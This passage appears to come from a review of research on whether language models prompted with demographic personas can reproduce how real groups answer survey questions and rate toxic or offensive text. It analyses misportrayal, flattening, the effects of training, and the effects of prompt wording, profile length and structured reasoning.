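To test the argument, the researchers recruited 3,200 people and compared their answers with those of four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. They chose 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also told each model to "speak from the perspective of" someone with that identity and collected 100 answers per question.

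All the answers were free text. Some questions were about what it is like to have the identity in American society, and others were about political issues such as immigration. Two labelling tasks, one of them on toxicity, covered only race or gender.

Six measures compared the four models' answers with those of members and outsiders, giving 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to outsiders in 32 of them for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it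 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

Some of these results may be too high because participants used chatbots. One researcher read the answers for four identities and judged that eight of the 100 outsiders writing as women had probably used a chatbot, but none of the women had. For non-binary people, the counts were six outsiders and two members. The researchers did not report this check for people with impaired vision. They had no reliable way to filter out chatbot-written answers, so they left them in. Two of the six measures use only the human answer closest to each model answer, so a few chatbot-written imitations could make outsiders seem much more like the models.

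Flattening was more widespread, with human answers varying more than model answers for nearly every model, identity and measure. When the models answered as non-binary people, their answers often described the same difficulty, having their pronouns ignored. The real non-binary participants included one who used both "he" and "they" and another who wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary.

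GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three points of a five-point scale in 100 answers. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because people placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. GPT-3.5's instructions included sample answers only for points 1, 3 and 5, which may have made it less likely to use 2 and 4. Comparisons of the answers' text do not have this problem, and they also showed less variety in the models' answers than in people's.

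Lutz and colleagues later found similar differences when they had five newer models describe themselves as members of various groups. The descriptions by non-binary personas were less varied and contained more words that set the group apart, while those by male personas were among the most varied.

### What the toxicity task shows

The toxicity task used three messages: a friendly but vulgar remark about a girlfriend, a message written in African American English, and "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Black, White and Asian participants said whether they found each message toxic and why, and the models answered as members of the same three groups.

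The researchers found no misportrayal on this task. But group members and outsiders gave very similar answers, so a model's answers couldn't have been much closer to the outsiders' than to the members'. The result therefore doesn't show that models portray groups accurately when they rate toxicity.

The models' answers were less varied than people's on this task too, but three of the four measures of variety compare the wording of the answers. If ten people call a message harmless for ten different reasons, their answers score as varied on these measures, although a dataset of ratings would contain the same label ten times. The study is therefore only limited evidence that models narrow the distribution of ratings.

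Later papers sometimes describe the study's findings more broadly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test of simulated survey respondents, cites it for the claim that models can't reliably portray identity groups, especially at the intersections of identities. But the most consistent misportrayal in the study was for single attributes, such as being non-binary, and it appeared in answers to open questions, not in labelling.

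A better test of misportrayal would use texts on which a group's members and outsiders disagree. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and content about Asian people as less toxic. The researchers suggest that greater sensitivity toward some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

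That would fit the model's tendency to exaggerate how much offensiveness ratings rise when it is given a Black or female profile, but the similarity is only suggestive. The outsiders in *ModelCitizens* gave their own opinions rather than imitating group members, and the Reddit comments that received the exaggerated ratings were not chosen for attacking these groups. A direct test would collect members' ratings and outsiders' guesses of those ratings for the same texts, then check which the model's ratings match.

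Evidence from another field suggests that simulated raters could misportray the groups they stand for. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity, Alignment, and Belief-Action Coherence?* (2025) cites a study of risky decisions in which models matched what people expected others to choose better than they matched what people actually chose.

### Does likelihood training cause flattening?

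Cross-entropy does not in fact reward a model for always choosing the likeliest answer. Suppose that 60% of a group's members call a comment offensive and 40% call it harmless. If a model gives "offensive" a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, so the model does best by reproducing the 60–40 split. At q = 0.99 the loss is 1.85, because it is very high each time someone says "harmless".

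Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved a general version of this point. They measure variety by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For the 60–40 split it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a model that always gives the same answer it is 1. Their theorem limits the gap between people's collision probability, C(p), and the model's, C(q):

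|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q) is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value. As it approaches zero, the variety in the model's answers must approach that of the people it learned from. The researchers also trained four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models had collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough data, all four came close to the human level.

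The theorem doesn't rule out flattening in practice. A model may be far from the optimum for a group that appears rarely in its training data. Even a perfect model of online text would reproduce only the variety in that text, so if most of what people write about non-binary people concerns pronouns, the model will give a narrow picture of the group. The first half of the argument, about who writes the text, could therefore explain some flattening without any fault in the loss function.

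### The effect of further training

None of the four models in the original study was a base model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat had been trained on human feedback. Wizard Vicuna had been trained to follow instructions, on data from which its developers had removed moralising answers. The experiments therefore show flattening in models trained on human feedback, although the theoretical argument doesn't cover some forms of that training. The experiments can't show that the original training on online text caused the flattening.

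Later research gives two reasons why further training might narrow a model's answers. One is that the examples used to teach it to follow instructions are narrow. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the more closely models fitted these examples, the less varied their output became. Larger models gave less varied output than smaller ones after this training, but larger base models were no less varied than smaller base models. Likelihood training thus passes on the narrowness of its examples, so the argument about the loss function still partly holds.

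The other reason concerns training on human preferences, in which people choose between pairs of replies. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proved that the standard methods amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. In theory, they lead to the distribution

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for reply y, r(y) is the reward estimated from people's choices, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equal probability and 60% of people prefer the first. The usual way of estimating rewards makes the first reply's reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first reply by about 58, so its probability rises from 50% to 98%. A modest majority becomes near-unanimity, and more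 data would not correct this.

Which kind of training narrows the answers more seems to depend on the model. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, a public training recipe. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey as respondents from 12 countries. The standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. This ratio fell to 0.59 after training on example instructions and was 0.64 after preference training, so nearly all the loss came at the first stage. The ratio fell much further for seven mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries (to 0.43) than for five Western ones (to 0.81).

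The models always gave their single most probable answer, so their answers could vary only through differences between the respondents' profiles. Ziaei estimates that under this rule even an ideal predictor's answers would show only 0.31 of the spread in human answers. A ratio of 0.59 therefore doesn't prove that the model's underlying probabilities are too narrow.

A comparison that let the models' answers vary is more convincing. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 interview questions about the economy. The models came from the Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. In all three pairs, the base model's answer distributions were closer on average to the human ones. The instruction-tuned models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in their word pairs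 as the base models' replies were.

The base models were still far from accurate. They beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons, measured by total variation distance. Instruction-tuned models usually did better when asked to state the percentages directly, as in the earlier tests by Meister and colleagues. A model may therefore estimate a range of opinion reasonably well but fail to reproduce it when it simulates individuals one by one.

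### Narrow distributions in rating tasks

The most relevant figures for harmful text come from Occhipinti and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned models averaged 0.274 on a measure of spread from 0 to 1, against 0.919 for their base models. The measure is normalised entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where pₖ is the probability of option k and K is the number of options. On a five-point scale, a model that puts 84% on one option and 16% on another scores about 0.27. A spread of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10% scores 0.91.

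The researchers report no human average, so these figures alone don't show how far either kind of model is from real raters. In the worked example about laws on women's bodies, the men's ratings have an entropy of 0.43 and the women's 0.65. Llama 70B's ratings vary too little with the woman profile (0.33) and too much with the man profile (0.79). Panels of four tend to understate how much a whole group disagrees.

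Narrow distributions matter most when a platform cares about a minority of readers. The invented group in which 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% would rate a comment from 1 to 5 has an entropy of 0.83. If a model sharpened this distribution by cubing each share and rescaling, the shares would become 91%, 6%, 2%, 1% and almost 0%, and the entropy would fall to 0.24. Mode accuracy would be perfect because the most common rating would stay the same, but the predicted share of members who give the comment a 4 or 5 would fall from 15% to less than 1%.

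Models can also miss disagreement on moral questions. In Ziaei's study, GPT-4o answered "never" for every respondent when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Most people agree, but Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A developer may want a chatbot to answer "never" consistently when it speaks for itself, but a simulated rater that does so hides a real difference of opinion.

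Recent work suggests that flattening persists. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026) found that simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did, although their ranking of questions by average answer matched people's fairly well (a correlation of 0.71).

### Many personas, few kinds of answer

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed profiles restore variety, using 1,144 personas that combined up to 26 attributes, including age, politics, hobbies and appearance. They call it persona collapse when many different personas produce only a few kinds of behaviour.

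Eight instruction-tuned models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 Americans. Coverage is the share of real people whose pattern of answers is close to that of at least one simulated person. Clustering is about 0.5 when answers are randomly scattered and approaches 1 when they form tight clumps. Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary.

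| | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Qwen 3 4B's answers came close to those of most of the real people but had only half the complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, gave very varied answers that mostly fell outside the human range, so varied answers are not necessarily realistic. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly improved complexity or coverage of the real people. CoSER-Llama, which is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on fictional characters, had much lower coverage than the original model.

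The results also depended on the task. On 131 moral scenarios, which are closer to judging harmful text, CoSER-Llama's personas used the widest range of answers of any model. Qwen 3 4B's personas used the narrowest range, and all gave the same answer on 17 scenarios. The researchers had no human answers to the scenarios, so they couldn't tell which range was more realistic. They didn't test base models or large proprietary models, and they didn't include a toxicity task.

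### Too alike within groups, too different between them

Some studies find that models exaggerate group differences, and others find that models erase them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers. In Xiao and colleagues' moral scenarios, by contrast, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave very similar answers for groups whose real members answered quite differently.

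"Flattening" can mean making the members of one group too similar to each other or making different groups too similar to one another, and using the word for both causes some of the confusion. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured the first. *When Synthetic Users Fail* rejects the claim that models do the second, at least for attitudes closely tied to identity.

A model that makes group members too similar can also seem to exaggerate the importance of the group. Suppose differences between groups account for 10 units of variance in people's answers and differences within groups account for 90, so group membership explains 10% of the total. If a model reproduces the differences between groups exactly but reduces the variance within them from 90 to 5, group membership will explain 10/15, or 67%.

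Some models also widen the gaps between groups. In the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, instruction-tuned models roughly doubled the distances between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. For simulated raters, comparing group averages would reveal an exaggerated gap, but detecting missing disagreement within a group would require the full distributions of ratings.

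### Temperature, names and other personas

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested three ways to reduce these problems. To counter flattening, they made GPT-4's wording more random by raising its temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. Its answers became as varied as people's on just one of four measures, the share of unusual words and word pairs, and only at 1.4, when it was writing nonsense.

Nonsense is less of a problem for ratings, because a researcher can read the probabilities of the five answer letters and adjust them directly. A temperature of T changes each probability pₖ to

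pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 3 would exactly undo the cubing in the invented example, but real errors are less regular. For Llama 70B's woman profile, the same temperature would change the rounded probabilities of the five options from 84%, 13%, 2%, 1% and 0% to about 49%, 26%, 14%, 11% and 0%. The alignment score s would rise from 0.675 to about 0.84, roughly the score of a uniform guess. A higher temperature spreads the probability across the options without adding information about who disagrees. It also adds disagreement on comments that people rate unanimously.

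Ordinary sampling also did not make the models' answers as varied as people's. Ziaei tried temperatures up to 1.0 with two models fine-tuned on survey answers. The spread of answers rose from 0.50 to 0.51 of the human level for one model and from 0.62 to 0.65 for the other. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 for the instruction-tuned models in their interviews, and the answers were still too similar to one another.

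To reduce misportrayal, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced group labels with names such as Darnell Pierre or Ebony Washington. Names often accompany what people write online, so they might evoke how members of a group write rather than how others describe them. With names, the models' answers as Black men and Black women were often closer to those of real members of these groups, with exceptions such as Llama 2's answers as Black men. Names made less difference for White men and women. These results support the researchers' explanation of misportrayal, but the method can't be used for non-binary people or people with impaired vision, for whom misportrayal was clearest, because a name doesn't show that someone belongs to either group.

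The third remedy is for researchers who only want a wider range of answers. The team asked the models three open questions, including what harms might come from an app for renting other people's personalities. They compared demographic identities with star signs, personality types, political leanings and short invented biographies. No model needed demographic identities to reach its widest range, and the biographies usually gave the widest. Part of that advantage came from models repeating details of the biography.

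This approach could help a safety team find harms or readings of a comment that it had overlooked. The approach can't estimate how many Black readers would object to the comment. As with the personas of Fröhling and colleagues, the extra variety also may not resemble the variety among people.

### Does naming an identity treat it as fixed?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also object that identity prompts can essentialise groups, which means treating a group's identity as a fixed, inborn nature that explains how its members think. Better accuracy would not remove this objection. A prompt that describes a person only as "a Black woman" implies that race and gender are what matter for the answer. GPT-4 began some replies with "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman, and some with "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man. The researchers worry that such output makes differences between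 groups seem natural and impossible to overcome.

Real ratings give the objection some support, since no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same text. But naming a group doesn't have to imply that its members think alike. Pollsters report results by race and age without suggesting that either determines anyone's opinion. A prompt that asks what share of a group would choose each rating leaves room for disagreement, while a request to speak as "a Black woman" invites a single typical voice. The researchers object mainly to using identities to add variety, where other personas work as well or better, but someone who wants to know how a particular group would rate a comment has to identify the group somehow.

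The researchers consider toxicity labelling one of the less harmful uses of simulated people because identity influences a judgement of toxicity but doesn't determine it. By contrast, only women can say what it is like to be a woman, so a model that answers that question in their place does more than predict their answers. The researchers also found their weakest effects on labelling tasks, and they accept simulated labels in some cases, such as datasets that would be too expensive to label by hand. Their broader ethical case against replacing participants still applies to labelling.

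The distinction between the two kinds of question is sound, but the toxicity results offer limited reassurance because they cover only three messages and three racial groups. Flattening does little harm if a developer needs only the most common rating of each comment, but it does much more if the developer wants to identify comments that a minority within a group finds seriously offensive.

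## Do other wordings, longer profiles or explicit reasoning help?

Naming a group in the prompt can make the model exaggerate the group's reactions or understate how much its members differ. Researchers have tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, adding detail to the profile, or having the model reason about the group before it answers. Wording changes the ratings a lot, but there is little evidence that any wording makes them more accurate. Long profiles do about as well as the average short one. Combining profiles with step-by-step reasoning improves estimates for a whole pool of raters, though much of the reported improvement seems to come from averaging many yes-or-no answers.

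### Small changes of wording

Beck and colleagues ran the largest early test, using 17 instruction-tuned models that are now several years old. They took 1,000 texts from each of seven collections, paired each text with five profiles, and compared the majority answer across the profiles with the model's answer without a profile. In the most extreme cases, adding profiles changed more than 80% of a model's labels. But no text's label changed under every model, and models whose labels changed more did not become more accurate.

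The two best models were InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-3, and OPT-IML, which has 30 billion parameters. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, adding a rater's real profile raised the share of ratings matched exactly from 43% to 44% for InstructGPT and from 42% to 45% for OPT-IML. Neither model improved on a score that weights rare and common labels equally, which suggests that the models had mostly learned to give the common labels more often.

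Beck and colleagues then kept the profiles the same and changed the rest of the prompt. Paraphrasing the instruction changed 10% of InstructGPT's toxicity labels and 15% of OPT-IML's. Removing the instruction, leaving only the profile and the text, changed 40% and 56% respectively. On a set of tweets labelled for racism and sexism, removing it changed 95% of OPT-IML's labels. Prompts without profiles were also sensitive to wording, so the profiles were not the main cause. A gain of one to three percentage points from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that profiles help, and Beck and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments with several wordings.

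They were more hopeful about using profiles to find texts on which people will disagree. If a model's answers vary between profiles, human raters may be divided too. The best model, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 0.62 on this task. That score is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. In the full toxicity data, where raters were unanimous on only 15% of comments, labelling every comment as contested would score about 0.92.

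### Interviews and surnames

Lutz and colleagues compared the common forms of prompt. They combined each of three ways to assign the role ("You are", "Think of" or an interview) with each of three ways to indicate race and gender (a plain description, labelled fields, or a title and surname). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2.

The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups. To detect stereotyping, the researchers counted words that appeared much more often for one group than for a reference group of White or male personas. For example, descriptions of Black personas often included "resilience" and "strength", and those of non-White personas often included "heritage" and "culture". Prompting with interviews and surnames produced the fewest such words in all five models, and the descriptions were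 usually more varied.

The wording of the prompt sometimes made a large difference. When told to think of a Hispanic person described in plain words, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompt was in English. When the prompt used an interview instead, it wrote all of them in English. The interview did not help every model. With the same plain descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B switched language in 8% of cases after "You are" and in 13% after an interview.

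Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A surname also doesn't clearly indicate age, education or religion.

Lutz and colleagues compared models' answer distributions on 100 opinion poll questions with those of eight American groups. This was their closest test to rating harmful text, which they did not study. For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, the average distance from the human answers was 0.14 with a plain description after "You are" and 0.12 with the same description in an interview. Random answers scored 0.25. Surnames brought no improvement, even in an interview. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers, and in 88% of cases the Llama model gave a single option a probability above 0.999. Obtaining the distributions differently might have helped these models more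 than changing the profile.

Prompts that work well for self-descriptions may not work well for ratings, because the two tasks have different goals. Lutz and colleagues argue that race and gender alone should not distinguish people's self-descriptions, so a prompt scores well if it makes the groups more alike. A simulated rater needs to reproduce any real difference in how groups rate a particular comment. Occhipinti and colleagues made the only direct comparison on rating tasks, and found that instruction-tuned models were slightly further from the groups' real ratings with the interview form than with "you are". Their interview stated the group directly, so using surnames to signal it remains untested on rating tasks.

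### From one attribute to eight

A longer profile gives the model more information, but more of it may be irrelevant or misleading. The richly described characters of Gajewska and colleagues, for instance, missed less hate speech but raised more false alarms. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested length more systematically by trying every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. The toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues had eight usable attributes, giving 255 profiles, and POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings had five, giving 31. The other tasks were sentiment, politeness and emotion recognition.

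The five models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the results over three wordings and shuffled the answer options. For the rating scales, they measured agreement with weighted kappa, in which a four-point error counts 16 times as much as a one-point error.

They conclude that agreement is highest when the prompt includes one to three attributes and falls when it includes all of them. The table gives their results for the two harmful-text tasks and the average over the single-attribute profiles, calculated from the published figures.

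| Task | Model | No profile | One attribute, average | Best profile | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.231 |
| Toxicity | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.299 | 0.258 |
| Toxicity | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.294 | 0.240 |
| Toxicity | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.100 | 0.064 | none better | 0.072 |
| Toxicity | Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
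| Offensiveness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.248 | 0.170 | none better | 0.175 |
| Offensiveness | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.186 | 0.136 | none better | 0.117 |
| Offensiveness | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.256 | 0.205 |
| Offensiveness | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.101 | 0.086 | none better | 0.087 |
| Offensiveness | Mistral 7B | 0.243 | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.223 |

The best profile looks good because the researchers picked it from many, using the same ratings they used to score it. Only one profile has all eight attributes, but 28 have two and 56 have three, so chance alone would usually make the best short profile look better than the full one. Chance doesn't explain everything, because the peaks came at fewer than four attributes, even though four attributes give the most profiles (70).

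It is fairer to compare the full profile with the average profile with one attribute. The full profile did better on toxicity with all five models, and it did clearly worse on offensiveness only with Llama. These results don't support the idea that adding attributes generally reduces agreement. A researcher who knew in advance which one or two attributes to include could do better, but the best choice differed between models.

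Compared with no profile, the full profile significantly reduced agreement on toxicity only for DeepSeek, and it significantly improved agreement for Qwen. Kamruzzaman and colleagues describe the losses as significant for most models, but their toxicity figures don't support this. The evidence for losses is stronger on offensiveness, where the full profile did significantly worse than no profile with Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

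Even those losses may have little to do with demographics. The prompt without a profile asked the model to rate the text, while the prompts with one asked how a person of a certain description would rate it, or told the model to adopt that person's perspective. Adding any one attribute lowered Gemma's agreement on offensiveness, from 0.248 to between 0.152 and 0.191, as we would expect if the change in the question caused much of the loss. Asking how "a person" would rate the text, with no further description, would have tested this.

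The attributes that helped the models most on toxicity were LGBTQ+ identity and the importance of religion. In the researchers' analysis of the human ratings, the importance of religion had the most influence of the eight attributes, but LGBTQ+ identity ranked seventh. Adding the rater's sexual orientation raised the share of exact matches from 30% to 46% for Llama and from 21% to 39% for Qwen, perhaps by shifting the general level of the models' ratings. For 82% of the ratings, the prompt would have said "heterosexual". More than half of all human ratings were "not at all toxic", so that word probably improved many matches by making the models more lenient, which requires no knowledge of how LGBTQ+ people's ratings differ.

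Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose a different explanation, that naming an attribute helps when its subgroups treat the same words as signs of toxicity. Their measure of this runs from −1 to 1. The explanation fits only some of their results. Race had the highest value on toxicity (0.25), yet naming it lowered Gemma's agreement from 0.230 to 0.195. The importance of religion had a value very close to zero, yet naming it helped Gemma more than anything else. On offensiveness, age had a higher value than race, but only race improved any model's agreement significantly.

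### Reasoning about the pool, then the group

Wang and colleagues based a prompt on their equation, which splits a rating into a baseline, a group deviation and an individual residual. The model first summarises the text and identifies any norm it might violate. It then estimates what share of a broad pool of raters would find the text offensive. Next, it considers whether this rater's group would find the text more offensive than the pool does, less offensive, or neither, and finally it answers yes or no for the individual. The instructions forbid reasoning of the form "as a woman, she would..." and tell the model to consider norms and context instead.

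One of their examples concerns a post about Canadians that 43% of raters found offensive. With no profile, a small Qwen 3.5 model trained for the task estimated that 10% of the pool would be offended. Given the profile of a Canadian rater, it raised the estimate to 30% but predicted no difference between the rater's group and the pool. When it also had to reason about the group, it estimated 40%, predicted that a Canadian would be more offended, and correctly answered yes. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

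The main comparison used nine models: three Llama and four Qwen models with 3 to 122 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The ratings came from DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN and were reduced to offensive or not offensive. All three prompt versions included written reasoning about the text and the pool. The second added the rater's profile, and the third also asked for reasoning about the group. The results therefore show the effect of adding profiles to a reasoning prompt and of adding one more reasoning step, but not the effect of reasoning as a whole.

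| Prompted models, average | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, balanced accuracy | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Groups, squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Whole pool, squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Whole pool, balanced accuracy | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The squared errors compare the share of raters for whom the model answered yes with the share who answered yes themselves. For the whole pool, a squared error of 0.191 corresponds to a typical miss of 44 percentage points, and one of 0.132 to a typical miss of 36 points.

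Profiles hardly changed the accuracy of individual predictions, but they reduced the error for groups, and more so for the whole pool. Adding reasoning about the group to the profile helped little on average and made one model much worse, raising the pool error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.089 to 0.202.

### Why averaging makes group differences easier to see

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to individual residuals cancelling out in an average. If the residuals are independent and each has a variance of σ², the sum of n residuals has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has a variance of σ²/n.

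Let ȳ be the average rating of n people, p̄ the average that their profiles would lead us to expect (baseline plus group deviation), and m the model's average prediction. The expected squared error is

E[(m − ȳ)²] = E[(m − p̄)²] + σ²/n

The first term is the model's error in predicting the expected ratings, which a profile might reduce. The second is noise that no profile can predict. There is no third term because the residuals average zero and are unrelated to the model's predictions.

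For a text that 30% of people with each profile find offensive, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose that profiles reduce the first term from 0.06 to 0.03. For single raters, the total error falls 11%, from 0.27 to 0.24. For the average of 30 raters, the noise is 0.007, so the total error falls 45%, from 0.067 to 0.037. The profiles are equally informative in both cases, but the improvement is much easier to detect in the average.

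The argument correctly explains why a test on individual ratings can miss a real benefit. But the noise term is the same with or without a profile, so it cancels when we subtract one error from the other. Less noise makes an improvement easier to detect, but not larger. Wang and colleagues found a larger improvement for the whole pool (0.059) than for groups (0.033), so something besides lower noise must have contributed.

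### When yes-or-no answers become percentages

The most likely explanation is how the researchers combined the models' answers. The prompt without a profile contains only the text, so it is identical for every rater. When describing their trained models, Wang and colleagues report using greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next word. If they also used it for the prompted models, each text got the same answer for every rater, and the predicted share of offended raters could only be 0% or 100%.

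Suppose that 40% of raters find a text offensive. If the model answers no for all of them, its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and if it answers yes for all of them, the error is 0.6² = 0.36. Adding profiles makes the prompts differ, so the answers can differ too. If the model answers yes for three raters out of ten, its prediction is 30% and its error is only 0.01, even if those three were chosen at random. Varied profiles can therefore reduce the squared error a great deal even when the answers don't reflect how the groups differ. The same applies to the group-level results, because women in a dataset have different ages and nationalities, so their prompts vary too.

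Every version of the prompt had the model estimate what share of a broad pool would be offended. Even without a profile, these estimates had a squared error of 0.065, half that of the averaged answers with profiles. Asking the model for the percentage is therefore a better way to predict how a whole pool would react than averaging its answers across profiles.

Profiles improved these estimates too, but less. When the researchers averaged the estimates from all the prompts for a text, the error was 0.051 with profiles and 0.050 with reasoning about the group. Much of the improvement came from averaging. When they scored each estimate separately, the error was 0.067 without a profile, 0.061 with one and 0.059 with the extra reasoning, and these differences were not statistically significant. Getting the lower error also takes about 81 prompts per DICES conversation instead of one, because each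 conversation had 81 raters on average.

The remaining benefit may come from reminding the model that people differ. Without profiles, the models estimated that 37% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of raters, but only 17% of them did. With profiles, the models' figure fell to 27%, and their estimates improved most for texts that divided the raters. Mentioning any particular person might have the same effect. Shuffling the profiles among the raters, or asking the question several times with some randomness but no profile, would show how much of the benefit depends on getting the demographics right, but Wang and colleagues report neither test.

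Yes-or-no measures, such as balanced accuracy, are less affected by this problem because they convert the predicted share back into a single answer. Profiles raised balanced accuracy for the whole pool by 0.7 percentage points, and profiles with reasoning about the group raised it by 1.7 points. These gains are a fairer indication of the benefit than the large fall in squared error.

### How well the model predicts a group's shift

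Reasoning about the group changed what the models predicted. With only a profile, they nearly always predicted that the rater's group would react like everyone else. Reasoning made them better at identifying which groups generally find texts more offensive, but they were much less successful at predicting when a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text. The best version got the direction right less than four percentage points more often than chance.

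Wang and colleagues also tested how replacing parts of the reasoning changed Llama 3.3 70B's final answers on POPQUORN. Its F1 score for individual ratings started at 0.458. Giving it the true share of offended raters raised the score to 0.549, so a better baseline clearly helped. Telling it whether the rater had actually departed from the majority raised the score to 0.525. But giving it the shift it had predicted for a different, randomly chosen text also raised the score, to 0.500, so its own predictions about the rater's group were evidently of little use.

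When the model received both correct values, it scored only 0.557, although those values are enough to work out the right answer in nearly every case. The written steps therefore influence the final answer without determining it, so readers can't assume that a rating follows from a sensible explanation of how a group would react. The explanations can also contain the stereotypes that the prompt was meant to prevent. For example, one model's output suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

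The particular sequence of steps may not be necessary either. When GPT-4o mini received a profile and reasoned freely, its squared error for the whole pool was 0.083, compared with 0.135 for the structured prompt, although the structured prompt was better at yes-or-no predictions for the pool. All but one of the prompted models had their built-in reasoning mode switched off, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

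### Lower average error, higher error for some groups

These gains and the finding by Occhipinti and colleagues that profiles moved instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings away from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women can both be true. Wang and colleagues average the group-level error over all the groups in three datasets, including age bands, education levels and 21 countries, and don't report the effect of profiles on each group. If profiles reduced the error by 0.04 for nine groups and increased it by 0.03 for a tenth, the average would still fall by 0.033, the improvement they found.

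The only breakdown by group is for a Llama 8B model trained on D3CODE. Its squared error was 0.255 for groups seen in training and 0.310 for unseen groups. There is no matching result without a profile, so we can't tell whether profiles helped either set of groups.

An estimate for the whole pool can be right even when the estimates for the groups are wrong. Suppose Black raters make up 20% of a pool, and a model overestimates by eight percentage points the share of them who would be offended, but underestimates the share among everyone else by two points. The errors cancel, so the overall estimate is exactly right. A platform that only needs the overall share could rely on that estimate, but the model would mislead a platform that used it to find out what Black readers think.

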